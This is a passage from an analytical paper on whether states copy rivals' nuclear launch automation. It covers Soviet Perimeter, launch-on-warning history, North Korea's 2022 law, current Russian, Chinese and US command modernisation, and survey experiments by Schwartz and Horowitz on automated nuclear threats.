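The lack of an American copy before about 1992 is therefore almost no evidence about whether states feel pressure to match a rival's system. It would be stronger evidence if secret files later showed that analysts understood the 1984 test when it happened.

The years since then are better evidence. For more than three decades American officials have known, or could have learned from the press, that Russia might have a system for retaliating without its leaders. No American government is known to have started a comparable programme. Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known proposal for one 26 years after Blair's article, and their main argument was that missiles had become faster. RAND analysts list a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand as one of three paths to an unintended nuclear war, which is a reason to want Russia to change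 its system but not to build another.

So knowing about a rival's system doesn't quickly force a state to copy it. But the United States was under little pressure when it learned of the Soviet system. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was poor and fairly friendly, and American submarines were hard to find. A government with weaker forces might have reacted differently in a period of greater tension.

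### American answers to the same fear

The United States had worried about decapitation long before Perimeter existed. It responded mainly with command aircraft, rockets that could broadcast launch orders, and predelegation.

The United States had rockets very similar to the Soviet ones. From 1967 to 1991, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. A crew had to record the launch order in the transmitter and fire the missile, and no sensor could start this process. Forces within range would hear the message as the missile flew.

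Predelegation served the same purpose in the United States as the bunker did in Perimeter. According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter had almost the same two conditions, but sensors checked them instead of officers. Blair called this an American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people authorised to launch. Until October 1968, the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or out of reach during an attack. President Johnson then had them changed to allow a limited response. Standing instructions like these can be nearly as rigid as a computer program, although an officer can still refuse to carry them out.

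The former Soviet officials explained Perimeter by their fear of a surprise attack and did not cite an American example. Two countries that both expect an enemy to target their leaders will want backup commanders and transmitters, whatever the other has built. If either side did copy the other, it was probably the Soviet Union, since American command rockets were in service seven years before work on Perimeter began. The American flying command posts were no secret either, and the 2001 chapter says that the Soviet Union could also send up its own in a crisis.

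The Soviet Union could hardly have copied American predelegation openly, because the United States kept the details secret. The National Security Archive, a research group, did not publish Eisenhower's 1959 and 1960 predelegation instructions until 2001.

The United States ended the round-the-clock flights of its command aircraft in 1990 and retired its command rockets in 1991. It restored neither after Blair's article, though either would have been a cheaper and safer way to match Perimeter than a machine with launch authority.

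### Launch on warning

By the early 1980s both superpowers had worked on ways to fire their land-based missiles before an attack was over. This looks like the closest Cold War example of one side matching the other, and researchers can use declassified records to check which side started first and why.

American interest in launching on warning began before there was a Soviet system to copy. The Soviet Union didn't begin its major programme of warning radars until the late 1960s. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower in 1959 that infrared sensors might give enough warning to launch missiles before an attack destroyed them. American officials disagreed about the idea from the start. A study for the National Security Council soon afterwards raised doubts about firing missiles on the basis of a warning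 system. A witness later recalled Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to avoid doing so.

Around 1970, Soviet officials began hinting at launch on warning. Vladimir Semenov, their chief negotiator in that year's arms talks, remarked that new warning systems would let a government launch its silo-based missiles before a strike landed. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, replied that relying on possibly mistaken sensors would be "very dangerous", and quoted the defence secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. If a rival's procedures create pressure to match them, the Soviet hints should instead have strengthened the American supporters of launch on warning.

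The Soviet Union passed up a clearer chance to match its rival. General Ogarkov, the senior officer in its delegation, hinted that launch on warning was already an assumption in American military manuals. Yet at about this time a high-level Soviet commission recommended riding out an attack before retaliating. The government rejected launch on warning and followed the ride-out policy in the 1970s. Podvig explains that American missiles weren't yet accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and that Soviet planners were content with a small retaliation. One Soviet document gives an assumed survival rate of only about 15 per cent for the mobile launchers, still enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

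American minds changed because of a threat to the silos. American officials expected the SS-9, a large Soviet missile, to carry several accurate warheads before long. In 1970 Paul Nitze, another member of the American delegation, saw three possible responses: building an American first-strike capability, adopting launch on warning, or moving all the missiles to sea. He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis but conceded that the country might have to adopt it if its silos were vulnerable. Harold Brown, also in the delegation, was more favourable. He thought that the mere ability to launch on clear warning would make attacking the silos risky and unattractive, and as President Carter's defence secretary he supported adding the option to the war plan.

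The best evidence that states match their rivals comes from Carter's presidency. The State Department reported that up to 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes, even from normal readiness. The American war plan then gained an option, on 1 October 1979, to launch Minuteman missiles under attack.

But Pentagon documents give other reasons. A 1978 study found that the option might deter the Soviet Union by creating "great uncertainty" about whether a first strike would work, though it rejected the option as a way of keeping the missile force effective. A later review called the option an interim measure that couldn't replace making the missiles less vulnerable. William Odom, the White House aide who passed on the report about fast Soviet launches, took it to mean that Washington might get less warning. In 1979 he argued for cancelling the American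 option, partly because it was aimed at "empty Soviet silos". His objection is a reason not to copy the Soviet Union, because the faster it could launch, the fewer missiles would still be in their silos when American warheads arrived.

According to Podvig, the Soviet Union also changed its plans in the early 1980s, hardening its missiles so that they could take off while warheads were hitting neighbouring silos. The order to launch still required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, whereas the American option was to fire before the first impact. The change would make sense as a response to the growing accuracy of American missiles, though Podvig doesn't say outright that this caused it.

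The Soviet side of this history is less certain than the American. Surikov told Hines that the real Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because informed leaders didn't believe their systems could survive an attack. Burr and Savranskaya describe more Soviet emphasis on launch on warning than Podvig does, and they also report that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had forbidden officials even to discuss it. None of these accounts describes Soviet leaders adopting a procedure because the Americans had it.

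Vulnerability explains both countries' choices better than imitation does. Each responded to the other's accurate warheads, not to its launch procedures.

The American option to launch on warning wasn't very usable. A 1981 Pentagon report examined an attack that began with submarine-launched missiles and found that the first hits on the command system would come 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order. The Reagan administration responded by spending more on command links, and it kept Soviet planners unsure whether it would launch on warning.

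Launch under attack proved hard to remove once the option existed. George W. Bush criticised high alert as a candidate and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture, even though the original Soviet threat was gone. The National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon. A state that automates under pressure may likewise not be able to reverse the decision when the pressure eases.

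### North Korea's 2022 law

In September 2022 North Korea publicly threatened automatic retaliation, a step the Soviet Union had decided against. Its new nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces and provides for an automatic strike under a plan decided in advance. Kim may have hoped that the threat alone would deter an attack, without any machine or standing orders to carry it out. In April 2024 the country held a drill of a command system it calls "nuclear trigger", but the drill didn't show whether such a machine or orders existed.

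Kim has good reason to fear decapitation. Since 2016 South Korea has openly planned to attack the North's leadership with conventional missiles and special forces if the North uses nuclear weapons. South Korea also has plans to destroy Northern missiles that are about to launch.

North Korea's rivals learned of the threat immediately because state media published the text. South Korea's defence ministry warned that using nuclear weapons would put the North on a path to "self-destruction". The following month the United States published a nuclear policy review, which stated that any North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime and committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2023 Washington and Seoul set up a group to consult on nuclear planning, and an American missile submarine visited Busan, the first such visit in about four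 decades. South Korea created a strategic command for its conventional missiles and other advanced weapons in 2024.

None of these rivals responded by automating or delegating their own launches. But North Korea tested a record number of missiles in 2022, so they would probably have taken many of the same steps without the law. South Korea also has no nuclear weapons to automate, and the United States had less reason to automate because it doesn't fear that North Korea could destroy its forces. South Korea may have made the original problem worse by keeping its plans to attack North Korea's leadership and improving the weapons that would carry them out, which gives Kim more reason to delegate or automate.

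### Medvedev, Trump and two submarines

In late July 2025 President Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to agree to end the war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, called each new ultimatum a step towards war with the United States. Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev replied online that Trump should recall his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. He added, apparently as a joke, that it didn't exist.

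On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two "nuclear submarines" to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He didn't say where they were going, or whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, as all American submarines are. The Pentagon gave no details, and there is no public confirmation that any submarine changed course. On 4 August the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down, noting that American submarines are always on duty, and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric. Trump and Putin met in Alaska on 15 August.

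The order made little military difference, if anyone carried it out. American missile submarines can already reach Russia from much of the ocean, and moving attack submarines would do nothing about Perimeter. Medvedev hadn't announced a new system or a change in alert, and he has no known role in launching Russian weapons, so the exchange is a poor test of whether states match a rival's automation. Still, when a senior Russian invoked automatic retaliation, the president responded by pointing to his submarines, which he could have done without moving any of them. Submarines are the part of the American nuclear force with the least need to launch quickly.

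### How much so few cases can prove

In only three of these cases did a government know or believe that its rival had automated, delegated or sped up its launch procedures and then clearly decline to copy it: the United States after it learned of Perimeter, the Soviet Union around 1970, and the United States after North Korea's law. Even if these cases were independent and typical, and governments matched their rivals 63 per cent of the time, all three would still decline about 5 per cent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The cases therefore show that governments can resist the pressure to match a rival, but three are too few to show that they usually do.

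The three refusals aren't fully independent cases, because two of them were American. The American cases also aren't typical. The United States had submarines that its rivals couldn't reliably find, and it was rich enough to repair its command system. The Soviet refusal is more informative because Soviet leaders were more exposed, but the evidence for it consists of sparse records and the memories of officials who disagree.

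Secrecy may also hide cases in which a state matched a rival's automation or delegation. Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for four decades, so a government that copied a rival's procedures in the 1990s might not have released the documents yet.

The best test of the argument would be a case in which a nuclear-armed state doubts its weapons would survive an attack and learns, in time to respond, that its main enemy has handed launch decisions to a machine. No such case is publicly known. Pakistan would be in that position if India automated its launch decisions.

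## What Russia, China and the United States are automating now

There is no public evidence that Russia or China has let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but both countries and the United States are automating other steps of nuclear command. If a rival's automation creates strong pressure to match it, U.S. purchases and the reasons officials give for them should show some sign of that pressure.

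The evidence is better for hardware than for software. Anyone with commercial satellite images can count missile silos and radars, and amateurs can track a warning satellite's orbit. But outsiders can't see the program that assesses a warning or the procedure that follows it. Most public claims about these come either from a government describing its own systems or from a rival, which may exaggerate.

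### Russia's sensors and its torpedo

By early 2015 Russia's last Soviet-designed warning satellites had stopped working, and it had to rely on radars alone. It launched the first of its new Tundra satellites that November and had launched six by the end of 2022. Outside observers think at least one has since failed. Russia has also built a ring of new Voronezh radars around its territory. Ukrainian drones damaged one of them, at Armavir in the south, in May 2024.

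These sensors are deployed but have gaps. A program that needs both a satellite and a radar to report an attack would miss attacks wherever either one is broken. There is little public evidence about whether Russia uses such a rule, or whether machine learning is involved. Perimeter, whose command rockets Russia is replacing, is still the best-documented case of Russian automation close to a launch.

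In 2018 President Putin unveiled Poseidon, a torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean without a crew. In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had released one and that the torpedo's reactor had run successfully. Poseidon's first carrier, the submarine Belgorod, joined the navy in 2022, and Russia launched a second, the Khabarovsk, in November 2025. The submarines are easy to verify, but Putin is the main source for the torpedo's performance, so it is safest to treat Poseidon as under development.

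Poseidon automates delivery, but a person would still have to order its release. After that it would have to navigate by itself, out of reach of most radio signals, so leaders might be unable to recall it if the war ended while it was on its way. It would also be too slow to give an American president a reason to decide faster. At 100 kilometres an hour, a journey of 10,000 kilometres takes more than four days, and at twice that speed it would still take more than two.

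The torpedo hasn't led the United States to build a similar weapon either. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, listed it among Russia's new weapons and described it as autonomous. The review proposed adding a less powerful warhead for submarine missiles and a new nuclear cruise missile for ships or submarines, but no uncrewed torpedo. About a day after Putin's announcement in 2025, President Trump said that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He was talking about matching their testing, which has nothing to do with who or what makes decisions.

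### China prepares to launch on warning

China is changing its procedures more than Russia is. The US Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, describes Chinese attempts to achieve an "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning.

The Pentagon thinks China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Such satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack while the warheads are still thousands of kilometres away.

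These times allow a rough estimate of how long Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to launch. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the satellite alert comes at minute four, 26 minutes remain. If radars pick up the warheads 4,000 kilometres away, travelling at six kilometres a second, confirmation comes about 11 minutes before impact. If the launch order has to go out five minutes before impact, as Blair estimated for American silos, Chinese leaders have 21 minutes after the satellite alert but only about six after the radars confirm it. With better software, they might be tempted to trust the satellites alone, which would give them 15 more minutes but no second check. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might take 15 minutes to arrive, which would leave them about six minutes after the first alert.

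The Pentagon also reports that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, as it would need to do to launch from many silos on warning of an attack. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023. China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch.

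The silos, satellites and radars certainly exist. The Pentagon is less sure about the procedure, writing that China "probably made progress" towards it in 2024 and will keep training for the rest of the decade. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese government white paper on arms control stops short of confirming the claim. The Pentagon published its report in December 2025, but War on the Rocks points out that much of the information stops in late 2024 or early 2025. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) explains that the nuclear section is shorter than in earlier years because the new format concentrates on recent information. China hasn't necessarily dropped a programme that the report leaves out.

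Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its change of doctrine than its growing number of warheads does. This seems right, because extra warheads help a country that plans to ride out an attack as much as one that plans to launch early, while good early warning is most useful to a country that plans to launch early.Ee­arly warning doesn't prove that China has such a plan, though, since a government that meant to wait could also use the warning to move its leaders and disperse its mobile missiles.

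China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning keeps that promise only if the warning is correct, so false alarms matter a great deal to Chinese engineers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a method that three Chinese experts proposed in 2021. The software predicts where a real object should appear on the next radar scan, draws a "gate" around that spot, and combines the results of several scans inside that gate.

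Suppose clutter produces a false return inside the gate on one scan in ten, and a real missile shows up on nine scans in ten. A program that reacts to a single return gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when no missile is there. If it requires returns on at least three scans out of four, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about 0.4 per cent and it still detects 95 per cent of real missiles. The extra scans take time. This is ordinary fixed-rule automation, and if it works, it makes China's neighbours and the United States safer too.

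### Does China have a dead hand?

Very little is public about AI in Chinese nuclear command. Yuan (2026) writes that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into NC3 but doesn't identify a Chinese system. Mennesson and Harjani, writing for the Singapore research school RSIS, found that China's official documents don't discuss the subject, although Chinese experts debate how AI could improve surveillance, missile guidance and targeting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences, but none of these uses gives AI a part in the decision to launch.

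The idea that China may be building an automatic response system rests on inference. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing's refusal to accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons was "raising concerns" that it might be considering a system to fire missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. China refused at talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, made the refusal public the next month. The newspaper cited no design, test or Chinese document for such a system, and reported that US officials didn't know how China's missile force would use AI in a crisis. It is also not a very careful source on nuclear matters, since the same article gives each of America's 400 silo missiles three warheads, when each carries one.

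China had other reasons to refuse. Its officials said that even discussing such systems with Washington would undermine deterrence. China turns down most proposals of this kind. It has not endorsed the declarations from the international summits on responsible military AI (SIPRI 2026). Suppose an analyst had put the chance of a Chinese dead hand at 5 per cent before Geneva. If China would refuse limits 95 per cent of the time with such a system and 70 per cent of the time without one, the refusal should raise the estimate only to about 7 per cent.

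In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't binding and doesn't cover AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications. But both countries were modernising their nuclear forces at the time, which shows that they could agree to restraint over launch decisions without halting that modernisation.

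Some Chinese experts also want to restrict automated retaliation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Xi may think differently because he distrusts his own officers. The US Department of Defense reports that he has removed two commanders of the missile force, among many others, and that the removals have reduced his confidence in the military's leadership. Horowitz suggested that a ruler in this position might prefer algorithms. But so far, Xi is known to have responded by bringing in officers from the navy and air force.

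### Where AI is entering American nuclear command

The United States is modernising far more of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than it is automating. Hays recalls that General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, called the main infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The military is therefore adding many smaller satellites in several orbits. In July 2025 the Space Force awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites in a new communications series, which should replace the current one by the 2030s.

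More satellites produce more data of uneven quality, and handling it is one likely use for AI. Today's nuclear warning satellites go through a strict certification process that tests whether they will do exactly what their designers intended, but many of the newer sensors don't. Hays thinks an alert from a certified satellite might be enough to wake the president. He asks how much weight officers should give an alert from a cheaper, uncertified one, especially if a machine-learning program has merged it with other data, and the government hasn't settled that question.

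The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missiles in a cluttered picture, and self-repairing communication networks are still being researched. Conventional forces are further ahead. Their networks use AI to combine data and shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. Hays considers these tools relevant to NC3, but the Air Force hasn't formally brought its version into nuclear operations.

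In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was a lower priority at the Pentagon than uses such as office work. They made an exception for the cybersecurity of NC3, where work on AI was continuing. By then the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp are outside analysts, so they could have missed a secret programme. But their judgement fits what the military has published, and a large programme to automate nuclear decisions would need money, contractors and years of testing, which are hard to hide completely.

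In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI to help people make decisions faster. He said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, and repeated the pledge to keep a person in the loop. He also said that his command needed data scientists with expertise in AI, which suggests that the work was at an early stage. Hays writes that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

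In the defence act for 2025, Congress also stated that AI should not compromise the principle requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. The fullest version of the human-in-the-loop pledge is in the Biden administration's 2022 posture review. Mennesson and Harjani report that Trump chose not to produce a new review in his second term. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons, but haven't formally committed to renouncing one.

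The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in January 2026. Its lead projects include work on drone swarms, battle planning, intelligence and office work. None is for nuclear command, though one aims to improve deterrence in general, so it could affect nuclear planning later. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. This ranking of risks would conflict with the "never" half of the always/never rule if it were applied to NC3.

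The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that human control of the launch decision isn't enough, because AI is already moving into intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. For example, Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in the spring of 2026 to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. No NC3 system was involved, and a rule about who may order a launch would not have caught the mistake.

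### Who is copying whom?

Since matching means automating the same step as a rival, the table sorts the current programmes by step.

| Step | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Satellites and radars deployed, with gaps | Satellites and radars deployed, more on the way | Satellites and radars deployed, replacements under development |
| Assessing the warning | Use of machine learning unknown | Research on fewer false alarms, use unknown | Data fusion deployed, more AI under development |
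| Deciding to launch | Fully automatic mode only alleged | Automatic response only alleged | Ruled out by policy |
| Sending the order | Perimeter's rockets deployed, replacement under way | Little public evidence | Fixed-rule systems deployed, AI for network repair in research |
| Delivering the weapon | Poseidon under development | AI for evading defences in testing | No known equivalent of Poseidon |

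The clearest similarity is in detection. The United States had infrared warning satellites in the 1970s, decades before China began to build a comparable system. China may be copying the United States, but it also had its own reason to want early warning once it had hundreds of silos that an enemy could target.

A rival may have gone further than the United States in two rows, deciding and delivering, but there is no sign of an American programme to catch up in either. The American projects in the other rows mostly continue work the United States began long ago.

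### What American officials say about their rivals' machines

American officials have sometimes spoken as if a rival's automation could compel the United States to automate too. The best-known case is Robert Work, who as deputy defence secretary said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete. He was talking about warfare in general, not nuclear command. He also said that the Pentagon would not give machines the authority to kill, and would delegate only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. His remark shows that a senior official took the pressure seriously, but it does not settle whether copying the competitor is the best way to compete.

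In August 2024, General Cotton discussed AI and launch decisions with reporters. The Washington Times reported that American forces prohibited AI from authorising nuclear operations "even though" China and Russia might not. Cotton said that Strategic Command had nothing like the computer that takes over the missiles in the film *WarGames*, and he hoped that the country's adversaries understood why one would be a bad idea. He suggested in the same briefing that the United States might need a larger nuclear force because of the threat from Russia and China, but he didn't call for it to lift the prohibition on AI.

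Some of Cotton's other remarks sound more competitive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) quotes him as saying in October 2024 that AI would provide "decision advantage" and that superiority in AI would strengthen deterrence. This is only weak evidence that the United States is automating to match a rival. Superiority depends on what the other side has, but a commander would want it even if the other side had no AI.

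According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising its missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3 all at once while integrating AI and autonomous systems. He attributed the urgency to emerging technologies and a complex threat environment. Either could include rivals' AI, but he evidently didn't single it out. At the same conference, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, discussed how to control escalation in a war between great powers. Perry World House quotes him as wanting limited nuclear options that could be used rationally, which requires careful choices by a president more than speed.

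These statements may not reflect what officials believe in private. Secret budget documents could refer directly to a Russian or Chinese program, and an official who wanted to match it might prefer not to say so. But the Pentagon usually publicizes a rival's progress when it wants money, as it does every year with China's warheads. If fear of Chinese or Russian nuclear automation were driving American spending, officials would probably say so publicly.

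### What Beijing and Moscow fear

Stanciuc summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which found fears among Chinese military researchers that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

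The earlier example of a launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour and a warhead with a destructive radius of five kilometres shows why this might worry them. If American leaders take 15 minutes to decide after a sighting and the missile takes another 30 to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 37.5 kilometres of where it was seen, and covering that circle takes about 56 warheads. If they decide in 90 seconds, it takes about 28. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, the faster decision cuts the number from about 17 to about four.

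But a president planning a first strike could approve it before the launcher is found and have the forces wait for a good moment, with no AI in the decision. The greater danger to Chinese missiles would be software that finds them. The 90-second figure is a forecast by two researchers, and there is no public evidence that the United States plans to decide that fast. Like the American worry about a Chinese dead hand, it is a guess about what a secretive rival might do.

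China's visible reaction has been to protect its weapons and build more of them. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026 it fired a missile from a submarine more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first test of that missile's full range. China is also preparing to launch on warning, which increases its reliance on fast software. But it is doing so in response to American weapons and sensors, and this would make sense even if the United States automated none of its decisions.

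Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size and shape of China's force have followed its leaders' judgement of who the main adversary is since the 1960s. China built its 1980s force with the Soviet Union in mind, and the present growth reflects a new adversary. On this account, American AI worsens an existing worry but did not start the build-up.

Beijing makes a similar accusation against Washington. When the Pentagon's report came out, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called its claims a "pretext for speeding up the upgrade of US nuclear power", The Edge Singapore reported. Russia's public complaints are mostly about missile defence. In May 2025 Moscow and Beijing jointly condemned Golden Dome as destabilising. Trump had announced the large American defence system that January. Neither government has said publicly that it must automate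 its launch decisions because the United States might.

### Why the United States is modernising anyway

Old equipment explains much of the American programme. The military would have to replace analogue electronics and satellites nearing the end of their lives regardless of what Russia and China automate. Digital systems make it much easier to add software, so the replacement itself will lead to some automation. But age doesn't explain why the new satellites will be so numerous and spread over several orbits.

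Rivals are putting pressure on American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with weapons that threaten its satellites and get around its radars. Hays lists Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons, Russian hypersonic missiles and China's larger arsenal among the reasons the old system no longer suffices. He also describes a gap in American radar coverage to the south, which became more worrying after China tested a weapon in 2021 that can partly orbit the Earth and approach from that direction. The natural response to these threats is more satellites and better radars. Hays doesn't include a rival's automation of its own command among the reasons NC3 has to change.

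General enthusiasm for AI explains a third part of the automation, especially the use of AI itself. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a rapid expansion of AI across the Department of War, including GenAI.MIL, which gives staff access to AI models. If enthusiasm is the main cause, AI should appear first where it is cheap and mistakes are tolerable, such as office work, and last in nuclear command. If fear of a rival's nuclear automation were the main cause, nuclear command should be among the first uses. The order that Scharre and Depp describe fits enthusiasm much better. Competition with China is part of that enthusiasm, but that competition is over AI in general.

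It may be too early to see states matching their rivals' automation. Perry World House argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, however fast laboratories develop it. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and he expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade. An American decision in 2025 to copy a Russian or Chinese system might not produce anything visible until the 2030s. Officials should give their reasons before any hardware appears, though, because a programme needs a justification before it gets a budget. So far, officials have publicly cited old equipment, new threats and the promise of the technology.

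## Survey experiments, war games and expert surveys

Governments have made few decisions about nuclear automation and have kept most of them secret, so researchers have put hypothetical ones to voters, politicians and officers. They can describe the same crisis to two groups, change one fact about the rival for one group, and compare the answers. The most direct test would be to tell half the participants that a rival had automated its launch decision, then ask everyone whether their own country should do the same. No published study appears to have done this, but several have tested parts of the argument.

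### An automated threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. Their scenario is set in 2030, when Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. One group read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other that a computer would make it and would launch if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

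The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. Those who read about the machine gave estimates 12.3 percentage points higher on average. They were also less willing to cross the line, and 20 per cent of them "strongly opposed" British missile or air strikes, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the version without it. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of people supported the strikes.

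The wording may have exaggerated these effects, because it said that a computer would decide "rather than Putin". For the second study, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version, and recruited about 1,060 people. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. Their willingness to cross the red line also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

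The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Each MP read both versions in random order, which makes it easier to detect a difference in a small group. MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but they thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
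|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the red line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

Oddly, MPs were more willing to give way to the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure how believable it was, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this uncertainty made them cautious. MPs may also have thought that a machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

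The result could also be luck. A nine-point difference is only about ten MPs. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would appear about 2 per cent of the time. But the MPs answered three main questions, and the chance of at least one such result in three unrelated tests is about 6 per cent. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, also reports the MPs' answers on a seven-point scale, where the shift was only 0.18 points.

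The scenario doesn't obviously favour either answer. Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to defend Estonia, so its people have reasons to resist. But the intelligence agencies' confirmation removes a doubt that would matter greatly in reality. The nearest real case is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India didn't accept it, but Pakistan had not automated its nuclear threat.

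### A motive that survivable forces do not remove

Secure second-strike forces on both sides don't remove the motive to automate in order to win a crisis. Such forces may let a state decide slowly, but a Russian leader who was sure his submarines would survive could still want a machine that made his threats more believable. Britain also has missile submarines, and the automated threat still made some people there more willing to give way.

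The motive is probably weak for most leaders, however. Suppose that the shift among MPs makes NATO nine percentage points more likely to stay out of Estonia, and that the Russian leader thinks a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for him as NATO's intervention. Automation then benefits him only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 0.09 points (9 ÷ 100). If there is still a 1 per cent chance that NATO will intervene, and the leader would not have fired in that case, a machine that really would fire raises the chance of nuclear war by a full point, about 11 times that limit.

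A leader who expects to lose power or his life after a defeat might see nuclear war as only twice as bad as NATO's intervention, which would raise the limit to 4.5 points. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that a government losing on the battlefield is more likely to take this gamble, and that its enemy is more likely to believe it has.

For everyone else, it makes more sense to claim to have such a machine than to build one. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this incentive to bluff in their August 2026 essay. They add that a government would be unlikely to share its source code to prove its claim, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A leader caught lying would also find it harder to make the next threat. But they think a reasonable chance that the machine exists may be enough to make an enemy consider backing down.

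Automating in return would do little for a country threatened by a rival's automated nuclear system. In a game of chicken, suppose that a driver loses 10 by swerving and 100 by crashing. If the other driver has already torn out his steering wheel, a driver who can still steer loses 10 by swerving, but would lose 100 if he tore out his own wheel too. Automating to coerce a rival therefore benefits the state that commits itself first, not the one that follows. It could still lead to a race if each government thought that the other was about to commit itself. NATO might also want an automatic response in place beforehand to deter a Russian invasion, but it would then run the risk of an accident even in calm years.

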